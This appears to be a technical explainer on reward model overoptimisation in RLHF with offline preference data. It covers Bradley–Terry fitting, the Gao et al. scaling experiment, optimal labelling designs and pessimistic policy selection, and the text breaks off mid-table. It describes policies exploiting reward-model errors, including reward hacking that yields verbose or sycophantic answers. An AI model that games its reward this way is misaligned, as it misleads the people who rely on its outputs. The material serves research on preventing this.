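# Data coverage and pessimism as limits on reward model overoptimisation with offline preference data

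## Reward models, offline comparisons and overoptimisation

A reward model is a learned function that scores a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement. Developers fit it to comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and many chat assistants have since been trained the same way. The reward model is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong about answers unlike those people compared. Training against it tends to favour the answers that it scores too highly. The result, which researchers call overoptimisation, is that further training raises the reward model's score while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

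The problem is worst with offline data, where people label all the comparisons before training starts. This is common because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. If training begins to exploit a mistake, no new labels will correct it.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. They then show annotators a prompt with two candidate answers, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a reward model to these preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model to raise the scores that the reward model gives its answers. At this stage the language model is called the policy, which means a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

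Liu and colleagues give an example record in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The record shows that the annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but it doesn't include the annotator's reasons.

Fitting a reward to such records requires an assumption about how labels arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(x, y) is the true reward of answer y to prompt x, then

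P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

σ is the logistic function, so two equally good answers are each preferred half the time, a reward difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable, which means it maximises the sum, over all records, of log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected one).

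Most of the theory concerns a linear reward, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers (features) describing the prompt and answer, and θ is a list of unknown weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that φ usually comes from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. For LLaMA 7B, the list has 4,096 entries. Developers normally keep training the features too, so the linear model is an idealisation, but every quantity in it has a formula. If z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) is the feature difference of a compared pair, the preference probability is p = σ(θᵀz), and fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on the z's.

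The precision of the estimate θ̂ depends on the information matrix per label,

M = the average of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the labelled pairs.

For any direction u in feature space, uᵀMu is the average of p(1 − p)(uᵀz)². It is small if the compared answers hardly differ along u, because labels on such pairs carry almost no information about that part of the reward. The weight p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 for an even contest and drops to about 0.045 at a reward difference of 3, since a label that anyone could have predicted adds little. With n labels and n large, the error θ̂ − θ is approximately normal with covariance M⁻¹/n. The estimate of uᵀθ therefore has standard error √(uᵀM⁻¹u/n). (Zhu and colleagues use a simpler matrix without the p(1 − p) weights, and let one constant account for them.)

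Even with a large dataset, some parts of a reward function can be estimated much less precisely than others. Suppose a reward model has two features and is fitted to 10,000 labelled pairs, and that in each pair either answer is about equally likely to be preferred. In 9,900 pairs the answers differ by one unit in the first feature only, and in the other 100 they differ by one unit in the second only. The weight on the first feature then has a standard error of 0.02, while the weight on the second, which is estimated from only 100 labels, has a standard error of 0.2.

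### Why comparisons need a baseline

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt therefore leaves every preference probability unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma that two reward functions produce identical preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes the same limit for comparisons of whole sequences of actions.

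This complicates measuring uncertainty, as Zhu and colleagues illustrate with a single prompt and two answers, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) or its negative, so the labels give no information about the first weight, and no amount of data will determine the reward of either answer on its own. The difference between the two rewards is the second weight, which the labels determine well. A method that measured uncertainty in the reward of one answer would report unlimited uncertainty, even though the choice between the two is easy.

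Measuring every policy against a fixed baseline policy that answers the same prompts avoids this problem. Let v be the average features of a policy's answers minus the average features of the baseline's answers. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels, so the policy's advantage over the baseline is vᵀθ, and the standard error of its estimate is √(vᵀM⁻¹v/n). Where M has no inverse, as in the two-answer example, the formula still works with the inverse taken over the directions in which compared answers differ, provided v lies in their span. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a baseline for this reason and recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Either choice keeps v close to the feature differences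 that people have compared.

### Training the policy against the estimate

Developers rarely maximise the estimated reward r̂ alone. They choose the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The reference policy need not be the baseline policy: the reference limits how far training can go, while the baseline fixes the zero from which rewards are counted.

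This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra β of estimated reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rivals by e. A very large β returns the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero the solution approaches the greedy policy, which maximises r̂ as if it were exact. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, too many to compute, so developers usually approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearrange the formula to express the reward through the policy, and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model.

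The formula also exponentiates errors in r̂. With β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 inflates its odds by a factor of e⁵, about 148. The KL penalty discourages large departures from the reference policy, but it applies equally whether an answer's reward is estimated well or badly.

### The 2022 overoptimisation experiment

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their models were from the GPT-3 generation and are small by today's standards, but the design has become the usual one.

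The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

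The gold score first rose and then fell. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

with a and b fitted separately for each method. The coefficient a governs the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at twice that distance, so four times the KL divergence that gave the best policy is enough to wipe out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, where it held. The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly, and fits poorly close to the starting point.

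Larger proxies had a smaller b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since provided one, in which the gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

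In this experiment, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the training sooner would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. The problem also occurs without an explicit reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall for DPO and related methods.

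### Why the highest estimate is too high

Part of the explanation is statistical and doesn't depend on neural networks. Suppose three options are each truly worth 0, and someone estimates each with an independent, unbiased, normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, according to a calculation by Smith and Winkler (2006) quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*. The average excess grows to about 1.5 with ten options and about 3.2 with a thousand, and a policy choosing among all possible answers has a great many options.

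*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes the same effect, which it calls the winner's curse or optimizer's curse, to any procedure that fits a model of an objective and then optimises against that model. It also notes that several existing corrections fix only the inflated score of the chosen policy, which does not improve the policy if it was a poor choice.

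True reward can still rise when the proxy overestimates the answers it selects, however. If the true reward and the error are independent and normal with equal variances, an answer estimated at 2 above average has an expected true reward 1 above average, and for one estimated at 4 the figure is 2. Choosing answers with higher estimates therefore still improves true reward, but by half as much as the estimates suggest. Gao and colleagues prove the general version and conclude that noise that is equally large for all answers cannot explain why their gold reward curves fall. They attribute most of the fall to optimisation moving the policy towards answers unlike those the proxy was fitted on, where its scores no longer track the gold model's.

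True reward can fall as estimated reward rises if the reward model's noise is uneven across answers. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores half of the answers exactly and the other half with an error of standard deviation 10. Answers with an estimated reward of 2 have an average true reward of about 1.2. For answers with an estimate of 4, the average is only about 0.05, because selecting for the higher estimate leaves almost entirely answers from the noisy half.

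In the linear model, M measures this unevenness. If the true reward in the two-feature example is flat, no policy is better than any other. A policy that can move one unit from the baseline in any direction will still move in the direction of θ̂ and appear to gain ‖θ̂‖. The mean square of this false gain is the sum of the diagonal entries of M⁻¹/n, and 99% of it comes from the feature with only a hundred labels.

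A large dataset gives little protection against overoptimisation if it contains few examples of what the optimised policy will choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that the winner's curse is most acute with a moderate amount of data, enough for a model to look accurate and stable but too little to check the optimised policy without relying on that model. Its example is assigning refugees to places, with roughly 30,000 observations. The argument seems to carry over to reward models, because high accuracy on held-out comparisons shows that the model works on answers like the labelled ones, and an optimised policy may produce few of those.

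### Variance and bias

The formula √(vᵀM⁻¹v/n) measures only variance, the error that comes from having too few labels in some direction and shrinks as labels accumulate there. M contains no information about bias, the error that remains however many labels people provide.

Bias can enter through the labels. If annotators favour long answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity and sycophancy among the most common results of optimising against learned rewards. Suppose the annotators' preference for length adds 0.1 to the apparent reward of each unit of length. In near-even comparisons between answers that differ by one unit, the standard error on the estimated weight for length is 0.2 after 100 labels, too large to distinguish the bias from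 noise. After a million labels the standard error is 0.002, but the estimate is still off by 0.1.

Error can also come from misspecification, which means that the true reward lies outside the family of functions the reward model can represent. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which is correlated with quality throughout the training data but stops helping beyond it. A reward linear in length will keep increasing past that point. The Bradley–Terry assumption that all annotators share one reward is another possible source of misspecification, since people differ in what they value and in how carefully they judge.

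The 2022 experiment captures only some of this. The gold model both supplied the labels and served as the truth, so the results could not show a gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name that gap as a further source of overoptimisation, and its absence from their set-up as the main limitation of their work. One of their sample prompts is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, best-of-n sampling chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy rated far higher but the gold model scored at −0.34, and this is overoptimisation as the experiment defines it. At n = 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would call that score a mistake in the gold model, but the experiment counts it as an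 improvement.

Developers can address the variance in two ways. They can use optimal experimental design to choose which comparisons people label, so that the data are informative where they matter for the policy. Or they can use pessimism, which takes the labels as given and penalises any policy whose estimated advantage is uncertain.

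## How optimal design chooses which comparisons to label

The error in a reward estimate depends on which pairs of answers people compare, and developers can calculate much of that dependence before anyone labels a pair. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that dates from the early twentieth century, uses this calculation to choose which pairs to label when the number of labels is limited.

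Developers usually have far more pairs than they can afford to label. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the common practice: a model generates several answers to each prompt, and developers pick two of them at random for annotators to compare. A design replaces the random pick with deliberate proportions. If the candidate pool contains pairs with feature differences z₁, …, z_N, a design is a probability distribution over the pool, with weights w₁, …, w_N. Pair i receives a share wᵢ of the n labels. The information matrix per label is then

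M(w) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

### Four criteria

One design may estimate the reward for length precisely and the reward for politeness imprecisely, while another does the reverse. To rank designs, statisticians reduce M to a single number, usually with one of four criteria named by letters.

| Criterion | Rule | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| D | maximise det M(w) | the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible reward weights around the estimate |
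| A | minimise trace M(w)⁻¹ | the sum of the variances of the estimated weights |
| E | maximise the smallest eigenvalue of M(w) | the variance along the least known direction of unit length |
| G | minimise maxᵢ zᵢᵀM(w)⁻¹zᵢ | the variance of the least known reward difference in the pool |

The A-criterion is directly linked to overoptimisation. In the earlier two-feature example, where 9,900 labels went to one feature and 100 to the other, the policy's mean squared false gain was the trace of M⁻¹/n, or 0.0404. Splitting the same 10,000 labels evenly would cut it to 0.0016.

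Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend the D-criterion for reward models because it needs no matrix inverse and no list of the answers whose rewards matter. It is also unaffected by the units of the features, which is useful with features from a neural network because their scales are largely arbitrary. G shares this advantage, but A and E don't.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

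Suppose for now that every pair in the pool is a near-tie, so that p(1 − p) is ¼ throughout and all labels are equally noisy. Then M(w) = S(w)/4, where S(w) = Σ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, and the estimated reward difference of a pair has variance 4zᵀS⁻¹z/n. Call zᵀS⁻¹z the scaled variance of the pair. In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, if the candidate differences span all d feature dimensions, three statements about a design are equivalent:

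- it maximises det S (D-optimality);
- it minimises the largest scaled variance in the pool (G-optimality);
- its largest scaled variance is exactly d.

They also showed that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, however large the pool.

For any design, the average scaled variance, weighted by wᵢ, is trace(S⁻¹S) = d, so the largest scaled variance is at least d. The scaled variance of pair i is also the rate at which log det S grows as wᵢ increases. If a pair's scaled variance exceeded d, moving weight to that pair would increase the determinant, so no pair's scaled variance exceeds d when the determinant is at its maximum.

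A pool of three pairs, with d = 2, shows the theorem at work.

| Feature difference | Equal weights | Scaled variance | D-optimal weights | Scaled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1/3 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1/3 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 2 |

The optimal design assigns no labels to (1, 0), since labels on (2, 1) and (0, 1) together determine the weight on the first feature. Labelling all three comparisons equally often takes 25% more labels to reach the same worst-case precision. The saving can be much larger in an uneven pool. If 99% of the pairs differ only in one feature and 1% only in another, the largest scaled variance is 100 under random labelling and 2 under the optimal design, so random labelling needs fifty times as many labels.

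The A-optimal design for the three pairs instead assigns about 69% of the labels to (0, 1) and 31% to (2, 1). Halving the scale of the first feature changes those shares to 59% and 41%, while the D-optimal shares stay at one half each.

The theorem also covers policies. If a policy and the baseline both choose among the candidate answers, and the pool contains every pair of answers to each prompt, the policy difference vector v is an average of candidate differences. Since vᵀS⁻¹v is convex in v, it can't exceed the largest scaled variance in the pool. The standard error of any such policy's estimated advantage is therefore at most √(4d/n). This is a form of uniform coverage, meaning that the data are enough to estimate the reward of every policy under consideration reasonably well. Even with a good design and 100,000 labels, the limit rises from about 0.04 for 36 features to 0.40 for the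 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B.

### From candidate pairs to a labelling list

The D-criterion is easy to optimise because log det S is a concave function of the weights, so it has no false peaks. The usual method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves one pair's weight at a time:

1. Compute the feature difference of every candidate pair and give all pairs equal weight.
2. Compute S and the scaled variance g of every pair.
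3. Stop if the largest g is close enough to d.
4. Otherwise take the pair with the largest g, multiply all weights by 1 − γ, and add γ to the weight of that pair. The step that raises the determinant most is γ = (g/d − 1)/(g − 1).
5. Return to step 2.

In the three-pair example, (0, 1) and (2, 1) tie at the start with g = 2.5. If the algorithm takes (0, 1), then γ = 1/6, and the weights on (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) become 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. Now (2, 1) has the largest scaled variance, 2.96. The next step has γ = 0.24 and gives weights of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.45. Over these two steps, the determinant rises from 0.67 to 0.69 to 0.78, towards 1, while the largest scaled variance rises from 2.5 to 2.96 and then falls to 2.61.

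The weights then have to be converted into whole numbers of labels. Scheid and colleagues multiply each weight by the budget and round up. However, if the weights start out equal, every pair keeps at least a small positive weight, so rounding up would send the entire pool to the annotators. An implementation has to drop the negligible weights first. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues instead draw each question at random with the probabilities in the design, which avoids rounding but adds some sampling noise.

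Both methods may select the same pair many times. The theory assumes the repeated labels are independent, so each should come from a different annotator.

The regret guarantee of Scheid and colleagues, described below, requires at least d² labels for d features, or about 17 million labels for 4,096 features. They say datasets usually contain 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons, which would meet this requirement for about 300 features at most.

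The pool must also be complete at the start. Scheid and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its error goes to zero if prompts arrive one at a time and it must choose a pair from each as it arrives. In their counterexample, the answers to every prompt but the last differ only in one feature, and the answers to the last differ only in another, so the second feature gets a single label however long the sequence is.

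### What changes when the labels are preferences

Some preference labels are noisier than others because the factor p(1 − p) depends on the true reward difference. The best design therefore depends on the reward that the labels are used to estimate.

Suppose the true weights in the three-pair example are θ = (2, 0). The reward differences of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) are then 2, 0 and 4, and their values of p(1 − p) are 0.105, 0.25 and 0.018. Annotators would almost always agree on (2, 1), so its labels carry little information. The D-optimal design now splits the labels between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and drops (2, 1). The previous design would need 22% more labels to reach the same determinant.

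The equivalence between D- and G-optimality also fails. The theorem still holds for the rescaled vectors √(p(1 − p))·z, but the D-optimal design then equalises p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, which isn't the variance of a reward difference. With θ = (2, 0), the estimated reward difference for (2, 1) has a variance of 84/n under the D-optimal design. Giving three quarters of the labels to (1, 0) and the rest to (0, 1) lowers this to 67/n.

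Exact ties maximise p(1 − p), but they are not always the best comparisons to label, because answers further apart in feature space have a larger zzᵀ. Along a single direction that affects the reward, the product of the two terms is largest at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

One way to deal with the unknown factor p(1 − p) is to drop it and use S in place of M. Scheid and colleagues justify this by assuming that the features and θ have length at most 1. Reward differences then stay between −2 and 2, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring it misjudges the relative information in two pairs by a factor of at most 2.4. With reward differences up to 4, the error could be a factor of 14. Mukherjee and colleagues make a similar approximation. They also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit when annotators compared two answers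 at a time.

Another way is to plug in a guess for θ, which gives a locally optimal design, meaning it is optimal only if the guess is right. Shen and colleagues do this in rounds. In each round they label a batch, refit the reward model, estimate p for the remaining pairs, and choose the next batch. The data are still offline in the sense used here, because labelling ends before policy training begins.

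A neural reward model adds a further approximation. Shen and colleagues apply the linear formulas to the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which change whenever the network is retrained. Liu and colleagues, whose D-optimal method selects annotators as well as comparisons, caution that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are.

### Centring features within each prompt

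Comparisons reveal only reward differences, so a design must use the feature differences between answers to the same prompt, not the features of single answers. An ordinary D-optimal design on the earlier pair of answers, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), would split its weight evenly between the two vectors and give each a scaled variance of 2, the best the theorem allows. But comparing the two answers can't determine the reward's weight on the first feature.

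Scheid and colleagues avoid this by building the pool from pair differences. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) address a different sampling scheme, which draws a prompt and then two answers to it independently, as one would from a policy. For each prompt, the average of zzᵀ is then twice the covariance of the answers' features around their mean. Because that mean depends on the design, the ordinary theorem doesn't apply directly. They prove a centred version for a single prompt, in which some distribution over its answers brings the largest scaled variance, measured from the mean, down to d.

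They combine these distributions into what they call a preferential G-optimal design:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over answers that is optimal in the centred sense.
2. Subtract the mean features under that distribution from the features of every answer to the prompt.
3. Compute an ordinary G-optimal design over all prompts and answers, using the centred features.
4. Keep only the frequency with which this design picks each prompt. Once a prompt has been drawn, draw its answers from the distribution found in step 1.

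The resulting design has a largest scaled variance of at most d². One factor of d comes from step 3, and the other comes from discarding that step's choice of answers. By the result for single prompts, the matrix of the step 3 design is at most d times the covariance matrix of the final design, so discarding those choices multiplies the scaled variance by at most d.

An optimal design over explicit pairs achieves a bound of d. Kim and colleagues' bound is looser because their method draws the two answers independently, at least in current proofs, and they leave open whether it can be improved to a multiple of d. Their method also has to solve a separate design problem for every prompt, which takes a lot of computation for a large pool. However, it produces a fixed sampler that developers can mix with samples from a policy, as Kim and colleagues do in a two-round training method.

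Comparing answers to different prompts would remove the need for centring, because prompt-only parts of the reward would no longer cancel. Shen and colleagues tested such comparisons and found that, for every selection method, they made labelling more efficient in most cases. However, the labels came from a reward model, and people may find it harder to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

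### How many labels design saves

Dope, a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, gives the clearest reduction in labelling. It extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from pairs to lists of answers, so an annotator can rank several at once. Each list contributes the differences between all its pairs of answers, and the optimal value is again d. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with uniform random selection, a design that averages the features of each list, a method that clusters the lists and samples from the cluster centres, and APO, an adaptive method that repeatedly selects the pair whose ranking is least certain.

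The measure was ranking loss, the number of pairs of answers that the fitted model puts in the wrong order. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, each with five answers, Dope needed 150 queries to match the lowest loss that APO, the next-best method, reached with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference dataset, each with two answers, Dope needed 300 queries to match the loss that the best baselines reached with 1,000. In a synthetic test with rankings of four answers, the figures were 60 and 100. All results are averages over 100 runs.

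These experiments suit the method unusually well because the true reward is linear in exactly the features that the design uses. Mukherjee and colleagues compressed the embeddings of questions and answers by random projection, to 10 dimensions for Nectar and 6 for the Anthropic data. Their features were all the products of one question coordinate and one answer coordinate, 100 for Nectar and 36 for the Anthropic data. They then fitted a linear reward in these features to the real preferences and used it to simulate new ones. The results show that design reduces variance, as the theory predicts, but not how it performs when the features miss something that people care about.

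Shen and colleagues tested design with a neural reward model, which had three hidden layers and took text embeddings as input. They used answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with an open-source "golden" reward model as annotator. In each round, eight selection strategies chose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000 candidates. The rivals to the Fisher-information design, which maximises det M with estimated preference probabilities, included:

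- the unweighted determinant, det S;
- entropy sampling, which picks the pairs closest to a predicted tie;
- maximum difference, which picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap;
- BatchBALD, a Bayesian method that picks the batch expected to be most informative about the model's parameters.

The Fisher-information design and a variant that adds the information from earlier rounds performed best on both datasets, and their results varied less across random seeds. Smaller batches, with more frequent refitting, also helped. The two designs' advantage over the unweighted determinant seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that adapting the design gave no benefit for pairs. That may be because Mukherjee and colleagues assume small reward differences, for which p(1 − p) hardly varies. An unconstrained neural reward model can produce much larger differences.

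### Whether near-ties deserve the labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical criteria waste labels because they consider only how wide a confidence interval is, not where it lies. For example, an interval from 1 to 5 for a pair's reward difference is wider than one from −0.2 to 0.3, but only the narrower interval leaves the preferred answer unsettled.

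The paper's practical rule is to label the pair with the largest value of the interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated reward difference. An example with d pairs, each testing a separate feature, shows the possible gain. The true reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small ε. A G-optimal rule spreads labels almost evenly until it has determined which response in the last pair is better, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the new one, before constants.

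On Anthropic's dataset, using fixed features from Gemma 2 2B and batches of 50 labels, Zhao and Jun's rule gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while picking predicted ties started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal selection stalled because it doesn't use the labels already collected. This explanation is doubtful, because their formula for D-optimal selection includes weights estimated from those labels.

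The argument is persuasive if the aim is to predict which answer people prefer in every pair, but weaker if the aim is to train a policy. Choosing the wrong answer in a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 loses only 0.1 in reward. Overoptimisation is harmful when the reward model overrates an answer by a large amount, so the width of the interval matters even when the sign is clear. Suppose an answer's advantage over the baseline is between 1 and 5, and a rival's is known to be 3. The first answer is certainly better than the baseline, but a policy that picks it because its estimated advantage is 4 could lose as much as 2 compared with picking the rival.

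### From reward accuracy to the resulting policy

Most of these studies evaluate the reward model itself. Mukherjee and colleagues count misordered pairs, and leave training a reward model for a language model to future work. Shen and colleagues measure how closely the reward model's ranking of 500 answers to each test prompt matches the golden model's. Zhao and Jun measure accuracy on held-out pairs.

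Some of the tests also use the reward model to choose an answer. Shen and colleagues used it to pick the best of 500 candidates and scored the pick with the golden model, and the Fisher-information designs again did best. The 2022 experiment produced overoptimisation with the same best-of-n selection, so this test shows to some extent how well the reward model holds up when selection can exploit its errors. Zhao and Jun used only eight candidates per prompt and judged the picks with two other reward models. Their rule beat all five baselines on average, but its lead over D-optimal selection was smaller than over some of the others, and some confidence intervals included zero. Neither study trained a language model against the resulting rewards. Zhao and Jun say that the effect of reward model quality on the aligned model remains an open question.

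Scheid and colleagues bound the quality of a policy, though only in theory. Their method, ODPO, labels pairs according to an approximately D-optimal design and fits the reward once. A greedy policy then picks the candidate answer with the highest estimated reward. They study the policy's regret, which is the largest gap, across all prompts in the pool, between the true reward of the best candidate and that of the chosen one.

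The greedy policy chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward under θ̂, so its regret is at most (θ − θ̂)ᵀz, where z is the feature difference between the best answer and the chosen one. This bound is at most the overall error in θ̂, which is of order √d, times the uncertainty in direction z. Since z is itself a candidate difference, the theorem applies to it and limits that uncertainty to at most about √(d/n). The regret therefore shrinks at the rate d/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

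Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. But the constants differ so much that, ignoring logarithms, the upper bound is roughly 18,000 times the lower one. With 36 features and 100,000 labels, the upper bound is still above 2, the largest regret their assumptions allow. The result supports the choice of design, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

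Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure a trained policy's performance directly. They work with general reinforcement learning, where annotators compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Their algorithm collects a batch of trajectory pairs, uses a greedy optimal design to choose which to label, refits the reward and trains the policy again. With a small number of preference queries, they report performance competitive with reinforcement learning that has access to the true reward. Each new policy supplies new trajectories for comparison, so the candidate pool changes as the policy changes. With offline data, the pool is fixed before policy training starts. If training leads to an answer whose feature difference from the baseline is three times as long as any in the pool, in the same direction, the standard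 error can be three times as large as the design allowed for.

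## How pessimism keeps a policy where the reward estimate is reliable

Once annotators have labelled the data, developers can't make the reward estimate more precise, but they can still use pessimism to avoid policies whose estimated advantage is uncertain. Pessimism selects the policy with the highest lower bound on its reward, whereas the greedy policy maximises the estimate alone.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, introduce pessimism with a few options whose average rewards are estimated from past trials, many for some options and few for others. The greedy rule takes the option with the highest estimate. The pessimistic rule computes a confidence interval for each option and takes the one with the highest lower bound. Their illustration has three options, and the numbers below are invented to fit it.

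| Option | True reward | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.00 to 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 |

The greedy rule picks option 2, whose few trials happened to go well, and loses 0.9 compared with option 1, the best option. The pessimistic rule picks option 3 and loses 0.2. Its loss can't be large if the intervals are correct, because it would pass over option 1 only for an option whose interval has a lower end above 0.60. Its choice therefore has a true value of at least 0.60.

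### The penalty in the linear model

With comparison data, the options are policies, and a policy's reward is its advantage over the baseline, vᵀθ. All these advantages depend on the same unknown weights θ, so one confidence region for θ gives an interval for every policy at once. The method has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by logistic regression and compute the information matrix M.
2. Form the confidence ellipsoid, which contains all weights θ′ with n(θ′ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ′ − θ̂) ≤ b².
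3. For each policy, find the weights in the ellipsoid that make its advantage over the baseline smallest.
4. Choose the policy whose smallest advantage is largest.

Step 3 has an exact solution. Write θ′ = θ̂ + δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

vᵀδ = (M^(−1/2)v)ᵀ(M^(1/2)δ) ≥ −√(vᵀM⁻¹v) · √(δᵀMδ) ≥ −b√(vᵀM⁻¹v/n),

and some δ in the ellipsoid attains this value. The policy's worst advantage is therefore

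vᵀθ̂ − b√(vᵀM⁻¹v/n).

The subtracted term is the policy's uncertainty width. It contains the same vᵀM⁻¹v that an optimal design is chosen to keep small before anyone labels a pair. The whole expression is concave in v, so when the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers, any local maximum found in step 4 is also a global maximum.

The multiplier b sets the strength of the penalty. For a single policy fixed in advance, a 95% interval needs b of about 2. But pessimistic optimisation uses the data to select a policy, so the bounds must hold for all policies together. In large samples, this means setting b² to the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features. That gives b = 2.4 for 2 features, 7.1 for 36, and about 65 for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. With so many features, the penalty could easily outweigh every estimated gain, and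 developers would probably have to tune b instead of deriving it.

The earlier two-feature dataset, which gave the weights standard errors of 0.02 and 0.2, shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the true weights are (0.3, 0), but the labels produce the estimate (0.3, 0.4), which puts the second weight two standard errors too high. A policy can move at most one unit from the baseline in any direction.

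| Policy | v | Estimated advantage | Width | Lower bound | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
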